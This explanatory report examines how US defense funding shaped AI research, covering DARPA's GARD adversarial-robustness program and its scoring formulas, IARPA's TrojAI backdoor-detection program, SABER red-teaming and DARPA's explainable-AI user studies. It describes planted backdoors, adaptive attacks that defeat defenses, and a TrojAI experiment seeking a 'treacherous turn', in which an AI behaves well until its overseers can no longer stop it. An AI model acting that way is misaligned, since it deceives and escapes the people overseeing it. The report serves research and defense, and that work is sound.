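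The most interesting finding is about deep learning, the use of large neural networks behind most modern AI. Some funding calls from 2017 and 2018 dismissed it. One described its "crippling fragility", and several told applicants not to use it at all. By 2020 and 2021 the tone had changed. A 2020 topic cited the success of self-driving cars as evidence that machine learning makes systems more effective, although such cars were still in limited trials. It also acknowledged that tiny disturbances easily defeat deep learning. A 2021 topic predicted, without a source, that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years.

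The topics in these series come from many officials, who work in different offices and may never have agreed with one another, so a change in the topics does not necessarily mean that the Pentagon changed its mind about deep learning. Officials who were sceptical in 2018 may still have been writing calls in 2021. Widder and colleagues also chose their examples by reading, and say that they did not set out to measure how common each view was.

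Widder and colleagues describe the relationship as "mutual enlistment". Professors learn to present their problems in the military's terms to improve their chances of getting funded, and officials fill their funding calls with whatever currently excites professors. In 2013, for instance, officials changed "belief formation" in a social science call to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm then popular in machine learning. This suggests that much of the influence over methods runs from universities to the Pentagon.

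The military seems to have more influence over what the methods are for. In 2010 DARPA asked for a "smart camera" that could recognize actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, when much of computer vision was about recognizing objects. The neuroscience topic in the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship call for 2016 included brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from brain injuries. Over the following years the topic shifted toward AI, and the interfaces became a way to connect soldiers to AI systems. The 2024 call was also meant to help train students "for the defense workforce", although the program pays for basic research.

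All of this is evidence of what officials asked for. Widder and colleagues read the calls, not the awards or the papers, and they acknowledge in a footnote that studying the awards would deepen the work. A professor could answer the neuroscience call by adding a page about soldiers to a proposal for the experiment she was already running. Showing that the funding steered her research would require evidence that she then ran a different experiment. Gururaja acknowledges that military funding partly supports his work, though not this project, which shows how loose the connection between funding and research topic can be.

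### How much money it takes to move a scientist

The best measurement of how funding steers researchers' choice of topics comes from medicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Scientists can propose nearly anything to the NIH through an open channel or answer a targeted call on a topic officials have chosen. The targeted calls tend to offer larger awards and better odds of funding. This let Myers measure how much extra money scientists needed before they would apply to work on a topic further from their own.

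He compared the text of each call with each scientist's earlier research to measure how similar they were. He then estimated a model that can be written like this:

chance of applying = α + σ × similarity + φ × money on offer + δ × expected number of rivals

The last term matters because scientists know that a large pot of money attracts many competitors. Without that term, they would seem to care less about money than they do. Myers compared σ with φ to work out how much extra money makes up for a less familiar topic. In a lecture, *The Economics of Science* (2024), he gives an elasticity of about 0.1, which means that a funder who offers 10% more can move a scientist about 1% further from her previous work.

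Getting a scientist to move by one standard deviation took four times the usual funds, or about $1 million more a year, according to the abstract of an earlier version of Myers's paper, in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Myers called a move of that size qualitatively small. By comparison, the Office of Naval Research pays its young investigators about $250,000 a year in total. Being in the top 1% for similarity to a funding call raises a scientist's chance of applying by roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile does, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

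Scientists have good reasons to stay in their current field. Dashun Wang and colleagues reviewed 26 million papers and found that researchers get fewer citations when they publish outside their home discipline, according to FQxI's *Risky Business*. Switching topics may also require new equipment and a year of reading before the first result.

Myers's result suggests that targeted money works mostly by selection, going to people who were already close to the topic. But he also found that scientists who won targeted grants changed direction significantly and that the change lasted. Steering scientists toward new topics seems to be expensive, fairly rare, and hard to reverse, at least for those with established careers.

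It may take less money to get AI researchers to change topics than it took with the NIH scientists. A biologist who switches from yeast to mice needs a different laboratory, but an AI researcher who moves from classifying pictures to defending the classifier can often use the same computers and much of the same code. The NIH scientists could turn down a targeted call and still apply through a large open channel. A professor of electrical engineering has fewer alternatives, since the DoD supplies most of the federal money in her field. Myers warns that his results apply only to targeted calls on the scale the NIH used at the time.

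### Open and specified topics at the Air Force

There is also good causal evidence from the military, though it concerns companies. In *Opening Up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied an Air Force program that pays small firms to develop technology. The Air Force traditionally told firms exactly what it wanted, such as an electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

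Howell and colleagues studied 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not previously won an award from the program. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and a firm's rank decided whether it won. The study used regression discontinuity, which compares firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it. These firms should be very similar, so later differences between them are probably due to the award.

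| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award, percentage points | Effect as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| A DoD contract outside the program | +11.4 | 69% |
| Venture capital investment | +12 | 178% |
| A patent | +8.9 | 79% |
| A highly original patent | +7 | 194% |

Winning an award on a specified topic had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, but it did make a firm more likely to win another award from the same program. Howell and colleagues consider this a bad sign because the program can end up supporting a small group of regular winners.

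The open competitions attracted younger firms with fewer military ties, so differences between the firms might explain the whole result. Howell and colleagues tested this in several ways. Openness still helped among firms that had previously applied for specified topics. They also used a machine learning model to rate how specific each conventional topic was, and found that winning an award on a vaguer topic increased patenting. The wording of a call seems to affect what similar firms go on to do, as well as which firms apply. Two of the researchers had ties to the Air Force or the DoD, though one held an unpaid position that gave her access for the study.

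These percentages can't be applied to professors, because the firms were developing products and the outcomes were contracts, investment and patents, none of which measures whether a firm changed its subject. The closest university equivalent would be a comparison of DARPA programs with the open-ended announcements of the Army, Navy and Air Force research offices. If the same pattern held, DARPA's approach would tend to produce professors who are good at winning more DARPA funding.

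### How to tell steering from selection, relabeling and training

A useful test of whether military money changes researchers' choices needs to compare researchers who got the money with similar researchers who didn't. Counting papers before and after a program starts won't show whether the money had an effect, because agencies often move into subjects that are already growing. Papers on adversarial robustness, for example, were multiplying before DARPA started GARD, its program on the subject.

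The obvious comparison group for professors funded by DARPA is the applicants it rejected. If the funded professors moved toward the topic of the call and equally qualified rejected applicants did not, that would be good evidence that the money steered their research. If both groups had been working on the topic for years and the winners simply produced more papers about it, the better explanation would be that DARPA selected people already in the field. The comparison would be harder to run at DARPA than at the Air Force's small-business program, because DARPA program managers don't have to follow a ranking, so there is no clean cutoff. DARPA also doesn't publish the names of rejected applicants.

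Turnover at DARPA offers another way to test whether funding changes researchers' choices, because the agency's staffing rules make program managers leave after a few years whether or not their subject is going well. If a professor's interests change each time a new manager arrives, and she had shown no sign of changing topic beforehand, the manager is probably steering her. Anyone using this test would need to check that interest in the old topic had not faded across the field, perhaps by tracking similar professors who rely on NSF grants.

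A researcher's papers are better evidence of relabeling than her proposals. A professor may mention drones in her Navy application and hospitals in her NSF application, then use the same dataset, method and test in every paper. In that case, the military language didn't change her research. If she starts testing her classifier on aerial photographs, or assumes an attacker who can repaint a vehicle but can't touch the software, the funder's problem has shaped her research. Briscoe's story is a reason to ask who wrote the military justification, and when.

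The effect of military funding on students' training would take longest to detect. The best test might be to compare two students of the same professor, one paid from a defense grant and one from a civilian grant, ten years after they graduate. Some American universities share payroll records that link individual students to grants with a research institute at the University of Michigan. But professors don't assign students to grants at random. A student who already wanted to work on drones would probably ask for the Navy project, so a difference between the two students might not be due to the funding.

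## What did defense programs do to research on adversarial robustness?

Defense programs gave researchers better tools for testing whether a model resists attack, and paid for a study of backdoors that few universities could have afforded. There is much less evidence that they changed the field's direction. Research on adversarial robustness was growing before the main programs began, and researchers still measure progress largely in ways that DARPA criticized in 2019.

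DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) is the best program to examine because DARPA's goals can be compared with what researchers later did. In its February 2019 solicitation, the agency described what it thought was wrong with the field and set numerical targets for improvement.

### The field in 2019

To fool an image classifier, an attacker can work out which small change to each pixel makes the correct answer less likely, make all those changes at once, and repeat. After a few rounds, the classifier may label a photo of a tabby cat as a toaster, although the photo looks the same to a person.

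Researchers had already published dozens of attacks and defenses by early 2019. DARPA's solicitation *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) described an arms race in which new attacks kept getting past new defenses, and a field "increasingly pessimistic" about the defenders' chances.

DARPA thought one existing defense, adversarial training, was promising. Engineers attack their own classifier with altered pictures while training it, and teach it the right answers for those pictures. This can protect against any attack that stays within a chosen limit, such as changing no pixel's brightness by more than 3%. But the training was slow, and it protected only against the kind of change the engineers had chosen. A classifier that withstands faint changes across a whole picture may still fail when someone puts a bright sticker in one corner.

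The agency also complained that researchers worked mostly on attacks that digitally alter still images, whereas someone who wants to fool a passing car has to alter a physical object, for example by putting a sticker on a street sign. Research on sound was further behind, and DARPA knew of no published physical attacks on audio systems, or defenses against them.

### What GARD asked for

GARD had three tracks. Theory teams would study why models are vulnerable and what limits how well a defense can work. Defense teams would build algorithms that resist broad classes of attack. A single evaluation team would build a testbed. DARPA barred any organization from holding both a research award and the evaluation award, so that no organization would evaluate its own work.

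Every defense team had to work on still images and on either sound or video. At least one test in each of the program's three phases had to take place in the physical world. DARPA suggested borrowing ideas from biological systems, such as the immune system, but warned that biological resemblance alone would earn no credit.

GARD excluded many topics from funding, including the theft of private training data, ordinary cybersecurity, methods that only detect attacks, and robustness to general noise. Noise such as rain on a lens is very unlikely to produce the exact pattern that fools a classifier, whereas an attacker can produce it every time.

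DARPA also excluded military systems and military datasets from GARD, which it called a basic research program. A professor could therefore spend four years on GARD and publish papers that look much like those of a colleague with an NSF grant, so it is hard to tell from her papers whether DARPA changed her research.

### Could published attacks test a new defense?

The oddest exclusion was that GARD teams could not devise new attacks. DARPA said the program would use only attacks from the literature, including any published while it was running.

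In the same month, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gave researchers nearly the opposite advice. The paper, a guide to testing defenses with a checklist of common mistakes, tells them to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works and to redesign the attack for that defense. An evaluation that gets this wrong is likely to have "fundamental and irredeemable flaws".

Suppose a defense rounds off every pixel value before the picture reaches the classifier. A standard attack makes tiny changes to the picture and measures how the classifier's output shifts, but the rounding erases those changes, so the attack gets no signal to follow and the defense looks excellent. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out of her calculations, find which changes fool the classifier, and make them large enough to survive the rounding. Published attacks may not include this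 trick, because the defense is new.

A year later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) applied this approach to thirteen published defenses. The researchers read each paper for possible weaknesses, built an attack around them, and got past the defenses. Many of the inventors had already tried to attack their own defenses this way, but not hard enough.

DARPA's rule, read strictly, doesn't fit the view that a defense should be tested with attacks designed against it. The program's schedule didn't fit that view well either, since DARPA delayed testing against attackers with full knowledge of the system until the third phase, two and a half years in.

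On a looser reading, a "published attack" could mean a published method, and adjusting that method to suit a new defense might not count as inventing an attack. DARPA let the evaluation team adapt published attacks to its test scenarios, but the examples it gave involved physical settings and limited access to the model, not a particular defense's weak points. The rule also kept teams from spending money meant for defenses on more attacks.

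GARD's practice seems to have moved toward the stricter standard. By late 2021 the program was offering a set of defenses that Google researchers already knew were broken, so that others could practice finding the faults (DARPA, 2021). Bruce Draper, by then the program manager, wanted researchers to learn "how to avoid common mistakes".

Testing practice has also changed outside the program. *GARD* (2026), which shares only its name with DARPA's program, presents a defense against backdoors in models that link images and text. It reports that two attacks designed for an opponent who knows the defense's procedures and settings succeeded less than 1% of the time. *WARD* (2026) also adapts attacks to its own defense, which protects AI agents from malicious instructions hidden in web pages. In both cases the designers tested their own defense, which is weaker evidence than an outsider's attempt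 to break it would be.

It is hard to credit DARPA with this change. The 2019 guide came out ten months before GARD's planned start, and the program's rules initially favored the opposite approach. GARD probably helped spread a lesson that other researchers had already worked out.

### How DARPA scored a defense

DARPA's two main scores use four measurements of accuracy:

- N is the undefended system's accuracy when nobody is attacking it.
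- P is the undefended system's accuracy under attack.
- B is the accuracy under attack with an existing, or baseline, defense.
- M is the accuracy under attack with the new defense.

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense restores:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares the new defense's gain with the baseline's gain:

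DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time (N = 0.95), and an attack cuts this to 5% (P = 0.05). Adversarial training raises it to 50% (B = 0.50), and a new defense raises it to 70% (M = 0.70). The DFOM is 0.65 / 0.90, or 0.72, and the DIBD is 0.65 / 0.45, or 1.44.

DARPA wanted teams to exceed these targets:

| | Phase 1, DFOM and DIBD | Phase 2, DFOM and DIBD | Phase 3, DFOM and DIBD |
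|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 2 | 0.95 and 3 |
| Sound | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 10 | 0.95 and 100 |
| Video | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 10 | 0.95 and 100 |

The new defense in the example meets the phase 2 image target for DFOM but misses the one for DIBD. Having both targets made sense because DIBD shows when a defense does worse than the baseline, which DFOM can miss. With these numbers, a defense that reached only 33% accuracy would pass the phase 1 DFOM target, although the baseline already reaches 50%.

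But if M cannot exceed N, DIBD can be at most (N − P) / (B − P). In the example this is 0.90 / 0.45, which is exactly 2. DARPA asked for more than 2, so even a defense that restored all the lost accuracy would miss the target. M could exceed N only if the defended system did better under attack than the undefended one did without an attack, which is unlikely because defenses usually reduce accuracy.

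The final targets require a weak baseline. For a DIBD above 3, the baseline must restore less than a third of the lost accuracy, so in the example B must be below 35%. For a DIBD above 100, it must restore less than 1%, so B must be below 5.9%, compared with 5% for a system with no defense. Near that point, small changes in B also change the score a lot. A perfect defense would have a DIBD of 180 if the baseline scored 5.5%, but only 90 if it scored 6%.

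These targets made some sense for sound and video in 2019, when hardly any defenses existed to serve as a baseline. But baselines were likely to improve during a four-year program in a fast-moving field, and each improvement would make the target harder to meet. DARPA said it would judge the scores alongside other factors, such as the computation and energy a defense used. It also warned that teams could game a simpler measure, N − M, by testing against a weak attack, but it gave no similar warning about choosing a weak baseline.

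### What GARD produced

Companies did much of GARD's work. Intel led one team with Georgia Tech. I-Connect007's *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks* describes their project as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort on object detection. Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, Google Research and the University of Chicago produced the public testing tools, according to DARPA's *GARD*.

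Their testbed, Armory, lets a researcher test a defense against known attacks under repeatable conditions. It relies heavily on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defenses. IBM created the toolbox before GARD, and Draper said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that the program "made it better". A dataset called APRICOT helps researchers study physical patches that fool object detectors, one of the gaps DARPA had identified.

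The program also paid for academic papers, some of which had little to do with deception. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) credits a GARD award titled "Provably Robust Deep Learning". The paper is about improving a classifier's results on the cases it handles worst, which is a problem even when no one is attacking the classifier.

DARPA wound down GARD in 2024 and passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. It had requested $10 million for the program that fiscal year and nothing for the next, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said the program had built "state-of-the-art defenses". DARPA's public accounts of GARD include no final DFOM or DIBD scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the teams met the targets.

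Armory has outlasted the program through its successor, Two Six Technologies' *Armory-library*, which credits an Army contract as well as DARPA's. The company planned to archive the original code in 2024.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Researchers usually measure robustness using a leaderboard called RobustBench. Its busiest track uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories such as trucks and frogs. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, about 3%, and uses a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack.

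Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 75.28% of images correctly under attack and 93.6% without an attack. That is a clear improvement on 2021, when *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* put the leading scores under attack at around 60%. But the model still misclassifies about one in four attacked images, and without an attack it is less accurate than the best ordinary model, which gets 99.5% right.

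GARD's formulas allow a rough comparison with DARPA's goals. If N is 99.5% and an undefended model scores zero under attack, which is close to what usually happens, the best model's DFOM is 0.76. That meets the phase 2 image target but is well short of 0.95. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a leaderboard model from 2020 that scores 43.21%. With that model as the baseline, the best model's DIBD is 1.74, and even a perfect defense would get only 2.30. GARD's own tests used larger images and different attacks, so its teams' scores could have been quite different.

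Models do worse on ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied photographs. The 30 ImageNet models that Bunzel examined average 73.1% accuracy without an attack and 46.7% under one, even though the attacker may change each pixel by only half as much.

Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered pictures, a drawback that most papers leave out. Bunzel compared them with ordinary models of the same or a similar design and found that their accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. A company that expects few attacks might reasonably choose an ordinary model instead.

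Adversarial training still dominates, although DARPA had hoped for a new generation of defenses. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studied four robust ImageNet models, all adversarially trained. The weakness that DARPA described in 2019 also persists. *Auto-ART* re-tested ten leaderboard models with attacks that measure the size of a change in other ways, and found failures that did not show up in the usual score.

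### Hidden backdoors and TrojAI

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behavior that someone plants in a model. For example, a traffic sign classifier might work normally except that it labels a stop sign with a small yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. Ordinary testing won't reveal the backdoor unless a tester happens to use the square. This worries intelligence agencies because they often use models that someone else trained.

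IARPA solicited proposals for TrojAI, a program on the subject, in May 2019 and started it in 2020. Its results are public in much more detail than GARD's. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the methods, the tests and many failures in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. The failures they report are more believable because they ran the program or worked in it, and so had reasons to present it well.

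The evaluators, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trained 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half. The models ranged from very small networks that check PDF files for malware to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Research teams received some of the models to practice on, then sent NIST their detectors in sealed software packages. NIST ran the detectors offline on hidden models, so no team could inspect the test models or find the backdoors by hand. In many rounds, NIST held back a third set of models to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the hidden test through repeated submissions.

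Even so, the first scoring rule misdirected the teams' effort. It heavily penalized confident mistakes, so teams spent a lot of time adjusting their detectors' confidence levels, for instance by never reporting a probability very close to 0 or 1. IARPA later switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

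Two approaches to detection emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers. It is fast and worked best on small models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behavior. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

Detectors often raised false alarms on clean models because some clean models had "natural" trojans. A classifier that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and anyone who notices this can exploit it just like a planted trigger. Detectors also tended to overfit to each round's models, and methods that worked on images took a lot of effort to adapt to text. Reese and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor with certainty without damaging the model.

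The evaluators are most worried about language models. In one round, four teams' detectors had perfect scores on a hidden test, but the test had only 12 models, so those scores were not strong evidence. When the evaluators then tried the detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, performance fell, in the worst case to roughly the level of guessing. A similar experiment on an earlier question-answering round, with 240 test models, lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05.

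In another experiment, researchers used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to detect when a language model's backdoor was active. The average score of 0.935 looked more encouraging, but training the probes required examples containing the trigger, and a defender who already knows the trigger has solved most of the problem.

TrojAI also studied a problem from alignment research that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until its overseers can no longer stop it. The evaluators tried to produce one in simulated environments with rewards that favored it. None appeared on its own, though the evaluators could easily plant one deliberately. The environments were so simple that the negative result is only weak evidence about more capable systems.

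TrojAI avoided one of the weaknesses in GARD's plan by hiding its test triggers, but it only partly solved the problem of attackers who adapt. In a round on Android malware, the evaluators checked existing detection methods to make the backdoors harder to find. However, many early rounds used simple attacks, and Reese and colleagues leave defenses against adaptive triggers mostly to future research.

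### SABER and fielded weapons

DARPA's current program on the security of military AI, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), does nearly everything that GARD ruled out. It is building a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. The team will develop new attacks and try them on military ground vehicles and drones. It can combine adversarial patches with hacking and electronic jamming.

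The program exists because researchers have demonstrated most attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. DARPA's *SABER* calls the risks to AI systems on the battlefield "largely unknown". An attack that works on a clean photograph may fail on a moving vehicle in the rain, or it may be easier than expected.

SABER has two nine-month exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the other it tries to make a drone fail its mission. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), the program manager's slides for applicants, explains the scoring. Evaluators measure the share of normal performance that the target keeps under attack, and the time and cost of the attack, and scale each from 0 to 1. The red team's score is 1 divided by a weighted average of the three.

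If an attack halves a vehicle's average speed, the vehicle keeps 0.5 of its performance. With a time of 0.4, a cost of 0.6 and equal weights, the average is 0.5 and the score is 2. An attack that left the vehicle a quarter of its speed, for the same time and cost, would score 2.4. That is a 20% improvement, the level Bastian's slides set for the third of the four experiments in each exercise. The formula works less well for the drone, because the slides list its failure rate as the measure under attack. If evaluators used that rate as written, a red team that caused more failures would get a lower score.

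DARPA gave BAE Systems a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The program is supposed to last 24 months, so it will run into early 2028 if that contract marks the start. Results may be slow to appear even then, because parts of the program are classified.

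SABER seems to have little room for ordinary university laboratories. The slides show a red team of companies, soldiers, government staff and research centers that work for the military, including UARCs. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that language models, which many academic safety researchers now study, are also outside the program's scope.

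### Would the field have grown anyway?

Adversarial robustness would very likely have become a large field without GARD. By 2014, researchers had shown that they could manipulate a model through its inputs. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published a year before DARPA's solicitation, mentions a public library of attacks called CleverHans and a 2017 competition in which teams attacked and defended classifiers. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) lists five software libraries for testing defenses, including the toolbox that GARD adopted.

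Researchers also had other sources of money. Google, IBM and Intel all had commercial reasons to study attacks on AI, and the NSF was a major funder of university computer science. GARD's teams included people who already worked on the subject, so the program seems to have selected people with an existing interest more than it changed what researchers studied.

If GARD steered the field, its effect should show up in the topics DARPA thought others were neglecting, such as physical attacks, sound and video. APRICOT and the physical tests are some evidence of this effect inside the program. Outside it, the four RobustBench tracks that Bunzel studied all use still images that the attacker alters digitally. In 2025, after GARD had ended, Bastian still complained in slides that most academic work "ignores physically realizable attacks". Funders usually stress what is missing, but DARPA made nearly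 the same complaint in 2019.

The case that defense money made a difference is stronger for TrojAI. Research on backdoors was new when the program began, although university researchers had already published the basic attack and an influential defense. The program often followed the field's interests, and it could study large language models only after Meta released one in 2023 that outsiders could modify. But it trained 19,264 models so that other people could test detectors on them, which is expensive, dull work that earns a professor few publications. A company would have had little reason to do this work and give the models away, and the project would have been far too big for a typical NSF grant.

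## What did defense programs do to research on explainable AI?

DARPA's Explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021, got computer scientists to test their explanations on people, which few did at the time. The results often disappointed the researchers. The program did a lot to popularize the abbreviation "XAI", though it didn't create the field. Some of its money later supported research on the inner workings of language models, which was very different from what DARPA had asked for.

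### The questions an operator might ask

David Gunning, the program manager, presented his plan to possible applicants in August 2016. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), he listed questions that users of AI systems could not get answered, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" He wanted explanations for people who depend on a system's decisions, most of whom did not build it.

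The program was meant for two kinds of user. One was an intelligence analyst, whose software searches a huge collection of pictures and video and flags items such as two trucks loading cargo. She has to decide which of these to report. The other was an operator who sends a simulated drone on missions, reviews afterward why it flew as it did, and decides what to let it do next time.

Most teams had to build both an explainable model and an interface to present its explanations, so DARPA wanted each team to include specialists in human-computer interaction as well as machine learning. A separate team would summarize the psychology of explanation and turn it into a computational model that could predict which explanations would work.

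Gunning's slides described three ways to make a model explainable. Researchers could change a neural network so that it learned features people recognize, such as wheels. They could use a more structured model from the start. Or they could treat the finished system as a black box, try many inputs, and fit a simpler model to its outputs.

DARPA assumed that the most accurate models were the hardest to explain. Its charts of this trade-off were "notional", meaning that nobody had measured the points on them. Matt Turek, who took over DARPA's explainable AI program in 2019, later presented some evidence against the assumption in *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*. He describes a technique that checks whether a classifier is using the right part of a picture, which raised accuracy on bird species from 82.3% to 85.0%. That is useful to an engineer, but users don't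 necessarily understand a more accurate classifier any better.

DARPA chose 11 teams to build systems. Universities led seven and were partners in the other four (Gunning, 2017, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). The 2016 slides had suggested $800,000 to $2 million a year for each team. If all 11 stayed within that range for four years, together they cost between $35 million and $88 million.

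The Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida studied the psychology of explanation. Its team wrote a long literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), whose recommendations included studying how "shoutcasters" explain video game matches to an audience. The team also described how an explanation changes a user's understanding, but building a computational model of that process proved too difficult.

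### How to score an explanation

Gunning's plan had five measures. The examples here imagine an analyst whose software looks for trucks.

| Measure | What evaluators check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Whether users find the explanation clear and useful | She rates it four out of five |
| Mental model | Whether users understand the system and can predict it | She expects it to miss trucks at night, and it does |
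| Task performance | Whether users make better decisions | She reports fewer false alarms |
| Trust | Whether users rely on the system when they should | She double-checks only its night-time results |
| Correctability (extra credit) | Whether users can find and fix errors | She adds night footage to its training data |

Satisfaction is the easiest to measure but the least informative, because people can like an explanation that is wrong. The analyst might rate a heat map four out of five even if she learned nothing from it about trucks at night.

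DARPA originally planned to test every team's system on common problems designed by the Naval Research Laboratory, but dropped this plan because it wanted to cover a wider range of uses. Instead, the teams designed and ran their own user studies, and the laboratory scored the study designs. This probably made the studies more varied and more careful, but nobody could rank the explanations against one another. The teams had much more freedom than the TrojAI teams, whose detectors were run on hidden tests that someone else had built.

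### What happened when people used the explanations

About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies, according to Turek. About 10,800 of them did the experiments unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some participants were experts, such as radiologists who looked at examples chosen to show how a system diagnosed collapsed lungs. The radiologists could predict the system's answer better than they could identify the condition. But most participants stood in for the analysts and operators DARPA cared about.

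In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues at Georgia Tech asked 280 online workers to predict the behavior of a system that answers questions about pictures, such as "What color is the umbrella?" Some workers saw a heat map of the areas that had most influenced the answer, or a chart of the system's confidence. Neither made a significant difference to their predictions.

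Practice with feedback helped much more. Workers who were shown the system's real answer after each of 50 examples later guessed its exact answer 51% of the time, compared with 21% for those who got no feedback. The workers who got feedback discovered, for instance, that the system was bad at counting people and went by the general look of the scene. The researchers also tried the tasks themselves and found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

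Researchers at SRI International and the University of California, San Diego, did better with a similar system. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020), 90 people predicted whether the system would answer correctly. Explanations significantly improved their predictions when the system was about to be wrong, which is when a user most needs help. But some of the explanations drew on labels and descriptions that people had already written for the pictures, which an analyst looking at new drone footage wouldn't have.

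More explanation was not always better. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, showed 124 people at Oregon State University an AI agent playing a simple strategy game. One group saw heat maps, another saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each move, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. But at several points in the game, the group that saw both was the worst at predicting the agent's next move. Its members also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

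The reward bars exposed a flaw in the agent. It predicted large penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, because it had sometimes hit friends at random during training. An operator would want to know about such a fault before a mission. Eight participants noticed it, all of whom had seen the bars, but most people who saw the bars missed it.

The clearest success came from a team led by the company Charles River Analytics, with the University of Massachusetts and Brown University. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a final study in which people played a small StarCraft II scenario and could hand some of their troops to an AI helper. After seeing explanations, players understood the helper better and scored higher. Some moved their own troops to keep the helper out of situations where it would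 fail.

However, the researchers had planted those failures. For example, one rule made the helper stop attacking when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Such a rule is much easier to explain than most real faults in a neural network. Players also had a guided tutorial and read explanations aloud. Some still rejected correct explanations because no human would fail that way.

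### Trust that matches reliability

An explanation can also do harm by getting people to trust a system too much or too little. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research funds university work on this problem through a program called Trust and Influence, and psychologists at the Air Force Research Laboratory study how pilots come to rely on automation. Their aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system when it is reliable and checking or overruling it when it isn't.

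Calibrated trust is hard to measure. Suppose a system answers 20 yes-or-no questions and gets 16 right. A user who accepts 16 of its answers seems to trust it as much as she should. If she accepts the 16 correct answers, she makes no mistakes. But if she accepts all four wrong answers and rejects four right ones, she makes eight mistakes, even though she still accepts 16 answers.

In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) recruited 160 people and used a system with exactly this accuracy to answer questions about cooking videos. Accurate explanations reduced errors, while the system's answers alone gave no significant benefit. When the researchers attached explanations from other questions, people made more errors than with no explanation. They also agreed with the system less often, although its answers were just as good.

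The results in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, 2020) are harder to interpret. The study recruited 220 people and kept data from 201. Adding explanations to the AI's verdict did not significantly improve people's choice of stories to share. Heat maps of important words lowered the rate at which people agreed with the AI from about 70% to 51%.

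Mohseni and colleagues present this as a success because people had realized that the AI was judging stories by their keywords, which is a poor method. But the AI was right 75% of the time in every group. People who saw the heat maps estimated its accuracy at 46% on average, while people who saw no explanation estimated 53%. On the stories in the experiment, the heat maps seem to have made people underestimate the AI even more. They might still have kept people from trusting the AI on new stories that fool a keyword detector, but the study didn't test this.

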